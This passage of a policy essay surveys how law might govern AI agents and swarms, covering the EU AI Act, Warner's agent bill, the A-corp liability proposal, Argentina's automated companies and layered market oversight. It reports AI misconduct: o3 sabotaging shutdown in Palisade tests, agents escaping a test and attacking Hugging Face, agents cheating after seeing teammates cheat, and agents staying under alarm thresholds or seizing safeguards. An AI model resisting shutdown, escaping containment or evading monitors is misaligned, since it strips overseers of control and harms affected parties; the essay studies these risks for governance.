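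The draft can also cover general-purpose groups because of how providers market them. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, regulators will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. A company that sold the ten-model group as an all-purpose assistant would therefore probably have high-risk duties, even though the compute threshold does not cover the group.

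BSA, a trade association for software companies, wants the Commission to change both rules. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that the maker of a harmless tool could acquire high-risk duties because another company further down the supply chain built the tool into something dangerous. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the provider and takes on those duties. BSA also complains that vague tests, such as whether a component is "genuinely separable", could extend a system's boundary to an entire business process.

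BSA represents companies that would bear the costs, but its point about responsibility is fair. The maker of a tool that copies qualifications into a table may not know who uses it to reject job applicants. But going back to classifying each component separately would reopen the loophole. The Commission could keep the rule that linked systems count as one and make whoever linked them the provider. That would cover the start-up that connected ten companies' models, but the household assistants would still have no provider. The complaint about boundaries is harder to answer, because a system that spreads through a whole business may have no clear boundary.

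The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and BSA was still asking for changes in September. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility.

### The dispute over agents

Agents that meet the definition of an AI system fall under the EU AI Act even though it doesn't name them. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, accept this but argue that the Act's duties fit agents badly. For example, providers of high-risk systems must meet standards of accuracy, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and often there is no correct answer to score it against. The Act also requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, but an agent that has already placed orders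 and sent payments may have no safe state to return to.

Gardhouse and Oueslati find similar problems with privacy and misuse. The Act's data rules assume that a provider has a complete dataset before release, but an agent keeps collecting data as it works. Providers of models with systemic risk must address misuse such as cyberattacks, while the companies that turn those models into agents have only general cybersecurity duties.

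Gardhouse and Oueslati's most important point for swarms concerns harm that arises from interactions between agents when no single output is dangerous. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges such risks but, they say, doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them. Without asking for a new law, they call for technical standards written with agents in mind and guidance from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

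In September 2026 the Commission sounded more confident, though it was answering a different question. Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development, and a Commission spokesperson responded that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that, in the Commission's view, providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Since August, the AI Office has also been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

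These powers are substantial, but they apply to models. The AI Office could use them against a developer whose model was behind most of a swarm, as in July. They would be of little use if the danger came from interactions among many companies' agents.

The Commission's account of its powers is open to doubt even for models. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". That could exclude the internal research model that most of the July attackers ran on. The Commission can reply that a developer planning to release a model has duties from the start of training, but that argument is weak if the developer never releases it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Joana Soares that experts disagree about how far the AI Office can act against a model that its developer has not finished testing,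 because the Act is built around products that enter a market. California's law is clearer on this point, since a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers exist but the AI Office lacks resources and political backing. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository, which is some evidence of weak enforcement.

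The Act does address interactions between AI systems in one phrase. Its definition of *reasonably foreseeable misuse* includes behaviour that may result from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The provider of a high-risk system has to plan for such misuse, so it cannot ignore what happens when its agent interacts with someone else's. The makers of the household assistants could probably have foreseen the rush for cheap electricity, but the duty would not apply to them because ordinary assistants are not high-risk.

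### An agent with a user's permission

US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a law that defines a kind of agent. His office's June press release, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026), describes an AI agent as a system that can perceive its environment, make decisions and act in pursuit of a defined goal. This is close to what engineers mean by the word.

The draft bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), uses a much narrower term, *custodial user agent*. This is a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform (one with more than 50 million American customers) on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The bill uses "agent" in the legal sense, which depends on permission from a principal. A fairly simple shopping program could therefore qualify if its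 user had authorised it, but a far more capable AI that acted for nobody would not.

Under Warner's draft, the number of agents mostly does not matter. A company that operates or offers agents registers once with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, however many agents it has. When the agency sets a fine, it treats each affected user as a separate violation, so a thousand copies that harm one customer count as one violation.

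The draft also bars an agent from passing a user's authority to an AI system that another company operates, unless the user has specifically agreed and the new agent has the same duties. If the assistant in the accounts example were a custodial user agent, its operator could start 20 copies of it without further permission. The assistant could probably also ask company B's model to check a tax code, because asking a question transfers no authority. But it would need the owner's consent before letting company B's agent make a payment. Under this rule, a person must approve every handover of authority between companies, which the AI Act does not require.

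Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and cited the attack as a reason for it. No user had authorised those agents to deal with Hugging Face, so they would not have been custodial user agents. A companion proposal, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant to the attack because it would require secure testing of advanced models before release.

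The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner's bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee. It notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorised.

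## Who is liable when AIs are hard to count

Under Warner's bill, a victim could look up the company that operates an agent. To win a claim, the victim would still have to show that the company's agent caused the loss, and by then the agent might no longer exist.

Arbel and colleagues built their story of the home network around this problem. The agents got into the defence contractor's network by entering default passwords, and the one that approved the routing appears in the logs as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". That agent could have been working for the user, for a crowd-sourced mapping service called MeshBoost that the agents had consulted, or for a stranger whose other agents had tricked it into helping.

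### Thin and thick identity

*Thin identity* ties every act of an AI to a human principal. Banks similarly check their customers' identities so that investigators can trace a payment to a person. *Thick identity* sorts AIs into separate, lasting actors with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty can apply to the one that misbehaved.

Thin identity would be enough if punishing principals always worked. Arbel and colleagues point out that a principal may be abroad, dead or bankrupt, and that even a careful one can't check every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. If a Walmart employee murdered several people, we would want the law to punish the employee and not only Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could easily have dropped it. Arbel and colleagues think AIs are in a similar position. An AI's goals come from its training data, the rewards it received in training,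 its developer's standing instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, so neither the developer nor the user knows exactly what those goals are.

A penalty deters only if it reaches the right actor. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town that blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them gets them, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own property before a court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two actors in the first case and as one in the second. Applying penalties to AIs would similarly require knowing which of them share goals, which is harder to find out than how many there are.

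### Model, instance, conversation or swarm

A court could treat the model as the AI that acted. That would be the right choice if every instance shared the same goals, as defenders of the unified view believe. If the instances don't share the same goals, withdrawing the model because one of them misused a password would penalise thousands of customers whose instances did nothing wrong.

Blaming the instance is more precise, but it may have run for only ten minutes. The conversation can last longer, since a user can reopen it months later. But the application can also load the saved text twice and continue each copy separately, and neither copy would be more original than the other. A different model could also take over the conversation, with all of its memories but none of the weights that shaped the earlier decisions. A swarm may be closest to what the victim encountered, but its members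 can change by the minute, and some may have contributed to the harm without information about what the others were doing.

Copying, merging and deletion complicate both kinds of identity. Copying creates more suspects, and a copy may be its original's ally or its rival. When agents merge their work, the result can reflect instructions from several principals and a mixture of goals. Deletion can destroy the evidence that would lead to a principal, and it leaves no AI to punish. People who run AIs also have a reason to make tracing harder, since they risk liability for what their AIs do.

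Experiments give only hints about what an AI treats as itself. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 attempts. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This may mean that some models care about the survival of their copies, but the warning also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, which could have had the same effect. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly to reduce resistance to shutdown, but the promise would do little to reduce it in an AI whose goals were limited to one conversation.

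### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by creating a new legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. Unlike the European Parliament's electronic persons of 2017, it would not depend on a robot or any other particular machine. Suppose that the company that sells the accounts assistant ran it through an A-corp:

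1. The company sets up the A-corp and puts money into it. A public register records the owner, gives the A-corp a number and stores a public key for checking its digital signatures.
2. The owner gives the coordinator the matching private key, which lets it spend the A-corp's money and make contracts.
3. The coordinator issues *tokens*, digital certificates that carry limited powers. Each of the 20 copies may convert records but not pay anyone, and company B's model may only read the tax codes.
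4. Before acting on a request, a bank checks the token against the register. If a copy tries to make a payment, the check fails.
5. If a payment still goes astray, its signature shows which token authorised it. The small firm can sue the A-corp, which still exists although the copies do not.

Every act that carries the certificate would count as the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not argue this about its agents, because the law would not recognise them as separate actors. The owner would normally lose no more than the money in the A-corp. Courts could hold the owner liable for more if the owner had put in too little, mixed the A-corp's money with other funds or ordered the wrongdoing.

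Businesses might insist on dealing only with well-funded A-corps, but a pedestrian cannot choose which AI is driving a car. Some businesses would also prefer not to know who was behind an agent. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to use A-corps, and require businesses to check their credentials. A shop would see the A-corp's number but not its owner's name, much as it can accept a payment card without knowing much about the cardholder.

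This scheme would largely solve the problem of thin identity for agents that comply. But agents that break into networks don't have to present a certificate to anyone, so the scheme would work better against bad payments than against break-ins.

### Would an A-corp become one agent?

Arbel and colleagues also claim that A-corps would solve the problem of thick identity without anyone having to study the AIs inside them. Their argument relies on instrumental convergence. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its AIs need, so the AI with the main key would give broad powers only to AIs that shared its goals.

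In an example from Arbel and colleagues, a user tells one instance of Claude to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the A-corp's key. It might start by letting the other look up taxis to the airport, and grant it more power as trust grows. If it trusted a rival too soon, the two would race to spend the A-corp's money on their own aims until the A-corp could no longer pay for computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect such failures to eliminate badly organised A-corps and leave those with coherent goals, as competition does with ordinary firms.

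They support this by reasoning and by analogy with firms. They have also built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but it tests only whether AIs react to incentives, not whether a group of them would sort itself into a stable agent. Evidence on that from other experiments is discouraging. Hao and Ho found that a little extra training changed whether copies treated one another as the same self. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A keyholder could choose its partners well and find that their aims had changed later the same day. Tokens that expire quickly would limit the damage, but they wouldn't make the group's goals more stable.

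The incentive also works only if the AIs care about the future. Drexler's bounded services would have no use for the money an A-corp will have next year, so developers who took his advice would weaken the threat that A-corps rely on. Owners could also weaken it by taking out the profits every month. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might do this, but suggest that some owners would instead let successful AIs spend part of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

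Even a perfectly coherent A-corp may have too little money at stake to take adequate precautions. Suppose it has $10,000 and its work has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $500,000 of damage to others, an expected loss of $50,000. A $2,000 safety check would prevent the accident. The A-corp would have $8,000 left if it paid for the check, but $9,000 on average if it didn't, because it can't lose more than it has. It would need more than $20,000 for the check to be worth buying. Requiring A-corps to hold enough capital or insurance could correct this, but somebody would have to assess how dangerous the work is to set the amount.

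Some critics say that Arbel and colleagues treat software as if it had feelings. They reply that their scheme only requires an AI to behave as though it were pursuing goals. That reply is sound, since a thermostat does not need to feel cold to respond to a change in temperature. Other critics worry that an AI could behave well until it was rich enough to do harm. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would keep its wealth where courts could see and confiscate it, and that other A-corps would have an incentive to protect the system that made them rich. This helps only while the courts and the law-abiding A-corps remain stronger than the one that turns against them.

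The third objection is that A-corps could end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the gains from automation will go to someone in any case, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that voters could tax A-corps and share the proceeds. But wealthy companies already influence elections and legislation, and A-corps might do the same.

### Duties on people and firms

Jack Balkin, who argued in 2015 against treating a robot's body as essential, would avoid most of this machinery. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describe AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. They think the law should place all duties on the people and companies that design, train, host and use the programs.

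Many legal rules depend on what a defendant intended, so a company might escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies that the law already uses for people. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intentions and ask whether the people responsible took reasonable care. A company that used AI to manage clients' money as a trustee would owe them the same high standard of care as a human trustee.

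American law sometimes requires proof of what a person was thinking. A public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule would deter people from speaking. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's programs have no freedom of speech to protect. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, a court should ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested the system and installed filters. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, and each would have duties matching its role.

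A court that judges a company's precautions has much less need to count AIs. A filter that reduces defamation, for example, works on every instance that uses it, so the court can assess that precaution without deciding how many AIs there were. Blycha and colleagues note that in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A court could rule on that claim without deciding whether the swarm was one agent or 700.

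Ayres and Balkin's approach still depends on thin identity. If the small firm can't tell whether company A's coordinator or company B's tax model caused the bad payment, each company can blame the other. It can also leave a victim with nothing if everyone took reasonable care and no stricter rule applies. Blycha and colleagues narrow this gap by pointing out that the law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. Agents have exceeded their instructions often enough that a company can hardly claim it was unforeseeable that another would.

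Gervais and Nay take a position between the two in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, based on a list of factors, and attribute it to people or companies. They conclude that this would serve the practical purposes of legal personhood without making AIs legal persons. This change is probably easier for courts to make, but it would not give an AI anything to lose.

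### What can a court take from an AI?

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. Christian List told Franklin and Rachman that the law already fills such gaps for companies. Even if no employee, manager or director is individually at fault, the company itself can owe compensation, and in some countries it can be guilty of a crime. Without something similar for AI, List suggests, harm from an AI might be like harm from an avalanche, with nobody to blame. A court can take away a company's assets, but List leaves open what the equivalent would be for an AI.

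To punish an AI, Arbel and colleagues would take its money and computing power, which is why they want A-corps to own both. A court could also cancel the AI's licences or tokens, which might be a stronger penalty if its goal depended on access to a particular market. Deletion would not deter an instance that was about to stop anyway or that had copies pursuing the same goal. Retraining the model may be the most useful response, but it is closer to repair than to punishment, and it would affect every customer's instances.

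Compensation is simpler than deterrence, because a victim can collect from an A-corp even if the AIs inside it have no stable goals and do not care about the loss. But an ordinary company with compulsory insurance could also compensate victims. The case for a new kind of corporation therefore depends mainly on whether it can change how AIs behave, and that part of the proposal has the least evidence.

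### Labels and registers

Chan and colleagues propose giving AI instances IDs, which would help with tracing under any of these liability rules. Each ID would combine a code for the system with a code for the instance, and link to past incidents and related instances. Suppose a fraudster's agent starts a dozen others, hosted by different companies, to make scam calls. If the telephone company records each agent's ID, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could often do this through internet addresses, although it might take longer.

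The ID scheme works without anyone choosing one unit as "the AI". If a user continues a conversation in two directions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to the original conversation. If someone combines several instances into one system, that system gets a new ID that can link to its members. These links show where an instance came from, but not whether it shares another instance's goals, so they help establish thin identity more than thick identity.

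A user can break the chain by pasting an old conversation into a new chat, or avoid it by running a model at home. IDs can also be stolen, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues would focus any requirement on uses with a large effect on the world, such as making big payments and contacting people. That would limit the cost and the loss of privacy, but it might miss the agents in the home-network story, whose only goal was a faster connection.

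In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed a broader system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would register AI systems as *legal objects*, each linked to one or more identified people or organisations. Their definition of an agent includes copies and groups, so these would also need someone responsible for them. Each registered system would carry legal terms, including the law in force at the time, that software could check before every act. Withdrawing a system's authority would act as a "legal kill switch". The register would also help establish who owns what an agent earns or creates, which matters to businesses as much as liability does.

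AULA would keep treating AIs as things that people are responsible for, so it would not depend on discovering the AIs' goals or making them fear a loss. Agents that nobody registers are a problem for it. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report from Anthropic that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Banks and suppliers could refuse to deal with such a copy, but that would not stop it from breaking into a computer. Checking every act would also require translating law into instructions that software can apply, and much of the law depends on words such as "reasonable" whose meaning judges dispute.

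### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina may become the first country with a legal category for companies run by AI. In June 2026, President Javier Milei announced a bill to create what he called "non-human corporations". Article 14 of the bill, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an *automated company* as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. The company would be liable, with its own assets, for any damage its AI caused. The rights and debts would belong to the company, so the AI would not become a legal person.

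Corporate lawyers told the news service CNA in July that an AI-run company under Argentina's bill would still need a human administrator to oversee it. The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, which run partly on rules written into shared digital ledgers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that these would need a human representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for their obligations at formation. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the bill's original text as allowing even boards made up of AI agents.

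The bill would create only part of an A-corp. The company could pay a victim from its assets, but the victim would still have to prove that the company's AI had caused the harm. Yonathan Arbel, one of the three scholars behind the A-corp, told CNA that the bill could benefit from requiring AI agents to have digital IDs when they deal with people and companies.

The government decided in August to amend the bill after criticism, mainly of the automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said the new text would require responsible humans. Some objections had little to do with AI. El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that, at a committee hearing that month, two provincial officials complained that the wider reform of company law would intrude on the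 provinces' powers.

The bill was still before the Senate in early October, and its text could change. Congress's ordinary session closed on 30 November. Bills not passed by then can become law before the end of the year only if the government puts them on the agenda of an extraordinary session, as Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* explains about another bill.

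## How to draft rules before the form is known

Argentina's senators are writing company law for businesses that hardly exist yet. If the senators wait until thousands of automated companies are trading, they will know much more about these companies, but owners, creditors and customers will have arranged their affairs around the old law. In 1980, the British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early on, people can control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his conclusion that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

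Little is known about a new technology early on, partly because it is still changing. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, its effects become evident only as people turn it into products, use them widely and build them into social and economic life. The EU ran into this problem with the AI Act. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) recounts that lawmakers first built the Act around AI systems and their uses. When ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models. If the models had appeared a year or two later, lawmakers would have had to amend a finished law.

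Waiting until the form is known could be worse. Suppose that by 2032 hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on agents that call one another through a protocol that keeps no record of who asked for what. Adding such a record then would mean changing all their systems at once, whereas today it would mean changing a few standards.

Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, several technical options instead of one, and designs that still work after someone makes a mistake. Legislators could follow this advice by putting the provisions most likely to be wrong in rules that officials can easily amend. It would also make sense to require early on any features that would be useful whatever form AGI takes but expensive to add later, such as logs and off switches.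 Collingridge also thought that many small units leave society more options than a few very large ones, but this advice is harder to apply to AI because having many small AIs makes it difficult to trace harm to anyone.

### Rules, standards and neutral wording

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a *rule*, because legislators decide in advance what it forbids. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard*, because a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for the courts that judge them.

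Suppose a rule about AI agents costs $10 million to write and $1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $21,000 to apply. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $20,000 a case, so it pays for itself after 450 cases. If agents change so much after 100 cases that legislators have to start again, the standard would have been cheaper. Standards are therefore better suited to a technology that changes quickly, unless it produces many similar cases before it changes.

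Kaplow points out that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is. A developer can check whether a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but "reasonable care" in connecting a thousand agents may have no definite meaning until a judge has ruled on it. Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A legislature that replaces a crude threshold with an elaborate formula has written a more complicated rule, but it has still made the decision in advance.

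*Technology-neutral* drafting describes what a technology does instead of how it works, and is meant to make a law last. An emissions trading scheme, for example, limits carbon without specifying how factories must cut it. The AI Act's definition of an AI system is neutral in this way, and it covers agents that did not exist when lawmakers wrote it. But a law can be neutral about techniques and still assume a particular arrangement of companies. Meyers and colleagues describe the Act's arrangement as a chain from model provider to system provider to deployer. Real products increasingly combine several models and services, and agents that move between tasks do not fit neatly into the Act's categories. Meyers and colleagues call for "value-chain neutrality", under which the law would not favour one way of dividing the work unless it had a clear reason, such as accountability.

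Critics doubt that any wording can do this. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), calls the principle "suboptimal and often self-defeating", and *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues that AI develops through emergent properties that nobody can predict. The history of the AI Act partly supports them, since lawmakers had to give up some neutrality and write rules for models in order to cover general models directly. Neutral wording also postpones choices more than it avoids them. If a statute covers "any arrangement of software capable of general tasks", somebody must still decide whether 30 agents on a message board count as one.

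### The model, the company or the use

Regulating the model has practical advantages. Training a leading model takes so many resources that governments can track which companies are doing it, as Caputo (2025) explains. The amount of computation also roughly predicts what the model will be able to do, so regulators can prepare, and the burden falls on a few large companies instead of on users. But Caputo sees growing evidence that developers no longer make most of their progress by enlarging the first stage of training, and rules based on the assumption that they do would work less well.

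Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which was released in September 2024 and did better than earlier models because it spent longer thinking about each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel would really be less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train.

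Even counting the computation is difficult. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the final training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data and 1 × 10²⁵ on a run that failed. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just above the American threshold, but the model falls below it if either of the smaller amounts doesn't count. A law could apply to models with dangerous abilities instead, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. Thresholds still have some use, since the July swarm ran almost entirely on one leading developer's models.

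Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. They compare AI with banking, where a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

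A law aimed at the company covers dangers that no single model creates. Suppose a company has a powerful agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Either might be acceptable alone, but together they could be dangerous. The law would also apply to careless guarding of trade secrets, sabotage by staff and models that the company uses only internally. It would not have to define what counts as a new model. Covered companies would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies, and again before any decision likely to increase the danger substantially.

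A company might try to avoid being covered by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look behind such arrangements, and that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous abilities that spread to small developers. A patchwork AGI would be a hard case of this kind. Ten independent companies could each spend $400 million, or $4 billion in total, without any of them being covered, and the start-up that connected their models might spend almost nothing.

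A third possibility is to regulate what people use AI for and the harm it does. An applicant whom software unfairly rejects for a job suffers the same loss whether one agent or 50 made the decision, so a hiring law doesn't need to distinguish between the two cases. But legislators have to list the uses in advance, and a general AI will have uses that nobody has thought of. Some dangers also arise before there is any use to regulate. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users probably won't be able to tell.

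Such laws can be more burdensome than they look. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. The bill was unusually sweeping, however, and Ball and Ramakrishnan were arguing for a rival approach. A law with a shorter list of uses would be less burdensome but would leave more uses uncovered.

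### The places where agents meet

If the danger comes from how agents interact, legislators could regulate the markets, platforms and protocols they use. Tomašev and colleagues give the most detailed plan for this. They think a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can monitor messages and payments more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings. Their plan has four layers, each meant to catch failures in the others.

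The first layer is *market design*. Agents would trade in a controlled environment, separated from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. Anything they sent out would pass through a monitored gate, and a person would check actions with serious consequences. Agents would put down a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they behaved maliciously or carelessly. They would also pay fees for problems they cause others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee to add text to a shared database if 95% of that text was already there, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.

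This layer also includes *circuit breakers*, automatic controls that slow or stop activity when it becomes dangerous. If thousands of household assistants tried to buy cheap electricity in the same minute, a circuit breaker could first raise the cost of each request, then limit how many each assistant could send, and finally pause all non-essential trading.

The next layer, *baseline agent safety*, consists of the tests an agent must pass before it enters the market. The agent would have to resist attacks, stop when an authorised overseer told it to, and run inside its own sealed environment. Regulators would retest it as their methods improved.

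In the *monitoring and oversight* layer, software would track the whole market as it ran, and trained human inspectors could intervene. Testers would attack groups of agents as well as single ones, and investigators would have tools to reconstruct how a failure spread. The *regulatory* layer would connect the market to outside institutions. Courts would need a way to hold groups of agents liable, perhaps as they do companies. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents, and governments would limit how much power and computing any one group could gather.

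Suppose that each layer misses one dangerous event in ten. If the layers fail independently, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one event in a hundred involves something that defeats every layer at once, about one in a hundred gets through. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their plan depends on the layers failing for largely different reasons, and they identify several problems:

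- The market is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every connection is also a way for something dangerous to get out.
- Agents could send more requests than people can check. If 10,000 agents each made one serious request an hour and each check took two minutes, the market would need 334 inspectors working without a break.
- Safety checks cost time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Certificates might let safe agents charge more, but nobody can always estimate the risk of a complex task in advance.
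- Agents may learn to stay just below the level that triggers an alarm.
- Somebody has to run the central registers and controls. A powerful company, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take them over and switch off the safeguards or turn them against others.

Tomašev and colleagues would deal with the fourth problem by keeping the triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. But honest operators can't adjust their agents to limits they don't know. Many of the other measures don't yet exist in a usable form.

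A more basic objection is that agents need not use the official market. The July swarm organised itself on a message board that OpenAI had never intended as a meeting place. A unified agent might do nearly all its work inside one company. Regulators would have more success with places that agents cannot easily avoid, such as banks and large cloud platforms. Meyers and colleagues observe that the AI Act barely considers platforms that host many models, although they could be vital for monitoring risks and sharing information. (Amazon and Microsoft, which run such platforms, supported the project behind their paper but are not responsible for its conclusions.)

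### Agencies and courts

Legislators can also leave the definition to an agency that can change it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation maintain a definition of frontier models based on the abilities that make them risky. The think tank notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, whereas California's statute requires only a yearly reassessment.

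Letting an agency update the rules would help with numbers that go out of date, but it may not help if the statute regulates the wrong thing. An agency that can raise a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations still has to apply it to a single model. To deal with a patchwork AGI, it would need the power to test and designate a group of systems, and legislators are usually more reluctant to grant such open-ended power. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regular updates would keep a compute threshold useful, because even an expert agency could not make computation a good measure of danger once other methods drive progress.

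American agencies also face a legal obstacle from two changes in how courts treat them, which LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) discusses. Until the Supreme Court ended *Chevron deference* in 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress before making decisions of great economic or political importance. A vague instruction to regulate "whatever form advanced AI takes" would invite a challenge on both grounds.

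Or legislators could wait and let courts apply existing law. A judge looks at a system that exists and harm that has happened, so the judge doesn't have to guess what form AGI will take. Other companies also learn a little more about what the law requires from each ruling.

But courts can rule only if somebody brings a case, and the parties may settle before a judge decides anything important, as they did in *Garcia*. Compensation is also a poor remedy for harm so large that no defendant could pay for it. Waiting for courts leads to the late half of Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time a series of judgments established how companies should connect their agents, millions of agents might already be connected differently.

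### The strategies under each form

| Strategy | Unified agent | Swarm | Formless distributed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate the model | Yes. One model can be tested before release. | Partly. It covers copies of a leading model but misses a group of smaller ones. | Mostly no. The general ability is not in any one model. |
| Regulate the company | Yes, if a large developer built it. | Partly. It covers a swarm that one large company runs, but not one from many small companies. | Partly. It covers the largest suppliers but not how their services combine. |
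| Regulate uses and harms | Partly. It covers what the agent does for customers, but not dangers during training. | Mostly yes, if somebody put the group to the use in question. | Partly. The harm is visible, but there may be nobody to hold responsible. |
| Regulate meeting places | Mostly no. The agent may need them only to pay or to reach outsiders. | Yes, if the agents use regulated platforms. | Partly. Exchanges are easier to find than boundaries, but some will take place elsewhere. |
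| Delegate the definition | Yes. The agency can keep up with new kinds of model. | Only if the agency may designate groups. | Partly. The agency still has to draw a boundary somewhere. |
| Wait for courts | Partly. A court can identify the developer, perhaps too late. | Partly. It depends on records that link agents to people. | Mostly no. Many small contributions may leave no clear defendant. |

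No strategy works fully under all three forms. Duties based on use and harm come closest because they start from something people can observe, but they give companies less guidance. A company that must "prevent foreseeable harm" learns exactly what that means only when a court rules on it, whereas it can calculate whether it will cross a compute threshold before it starts training.

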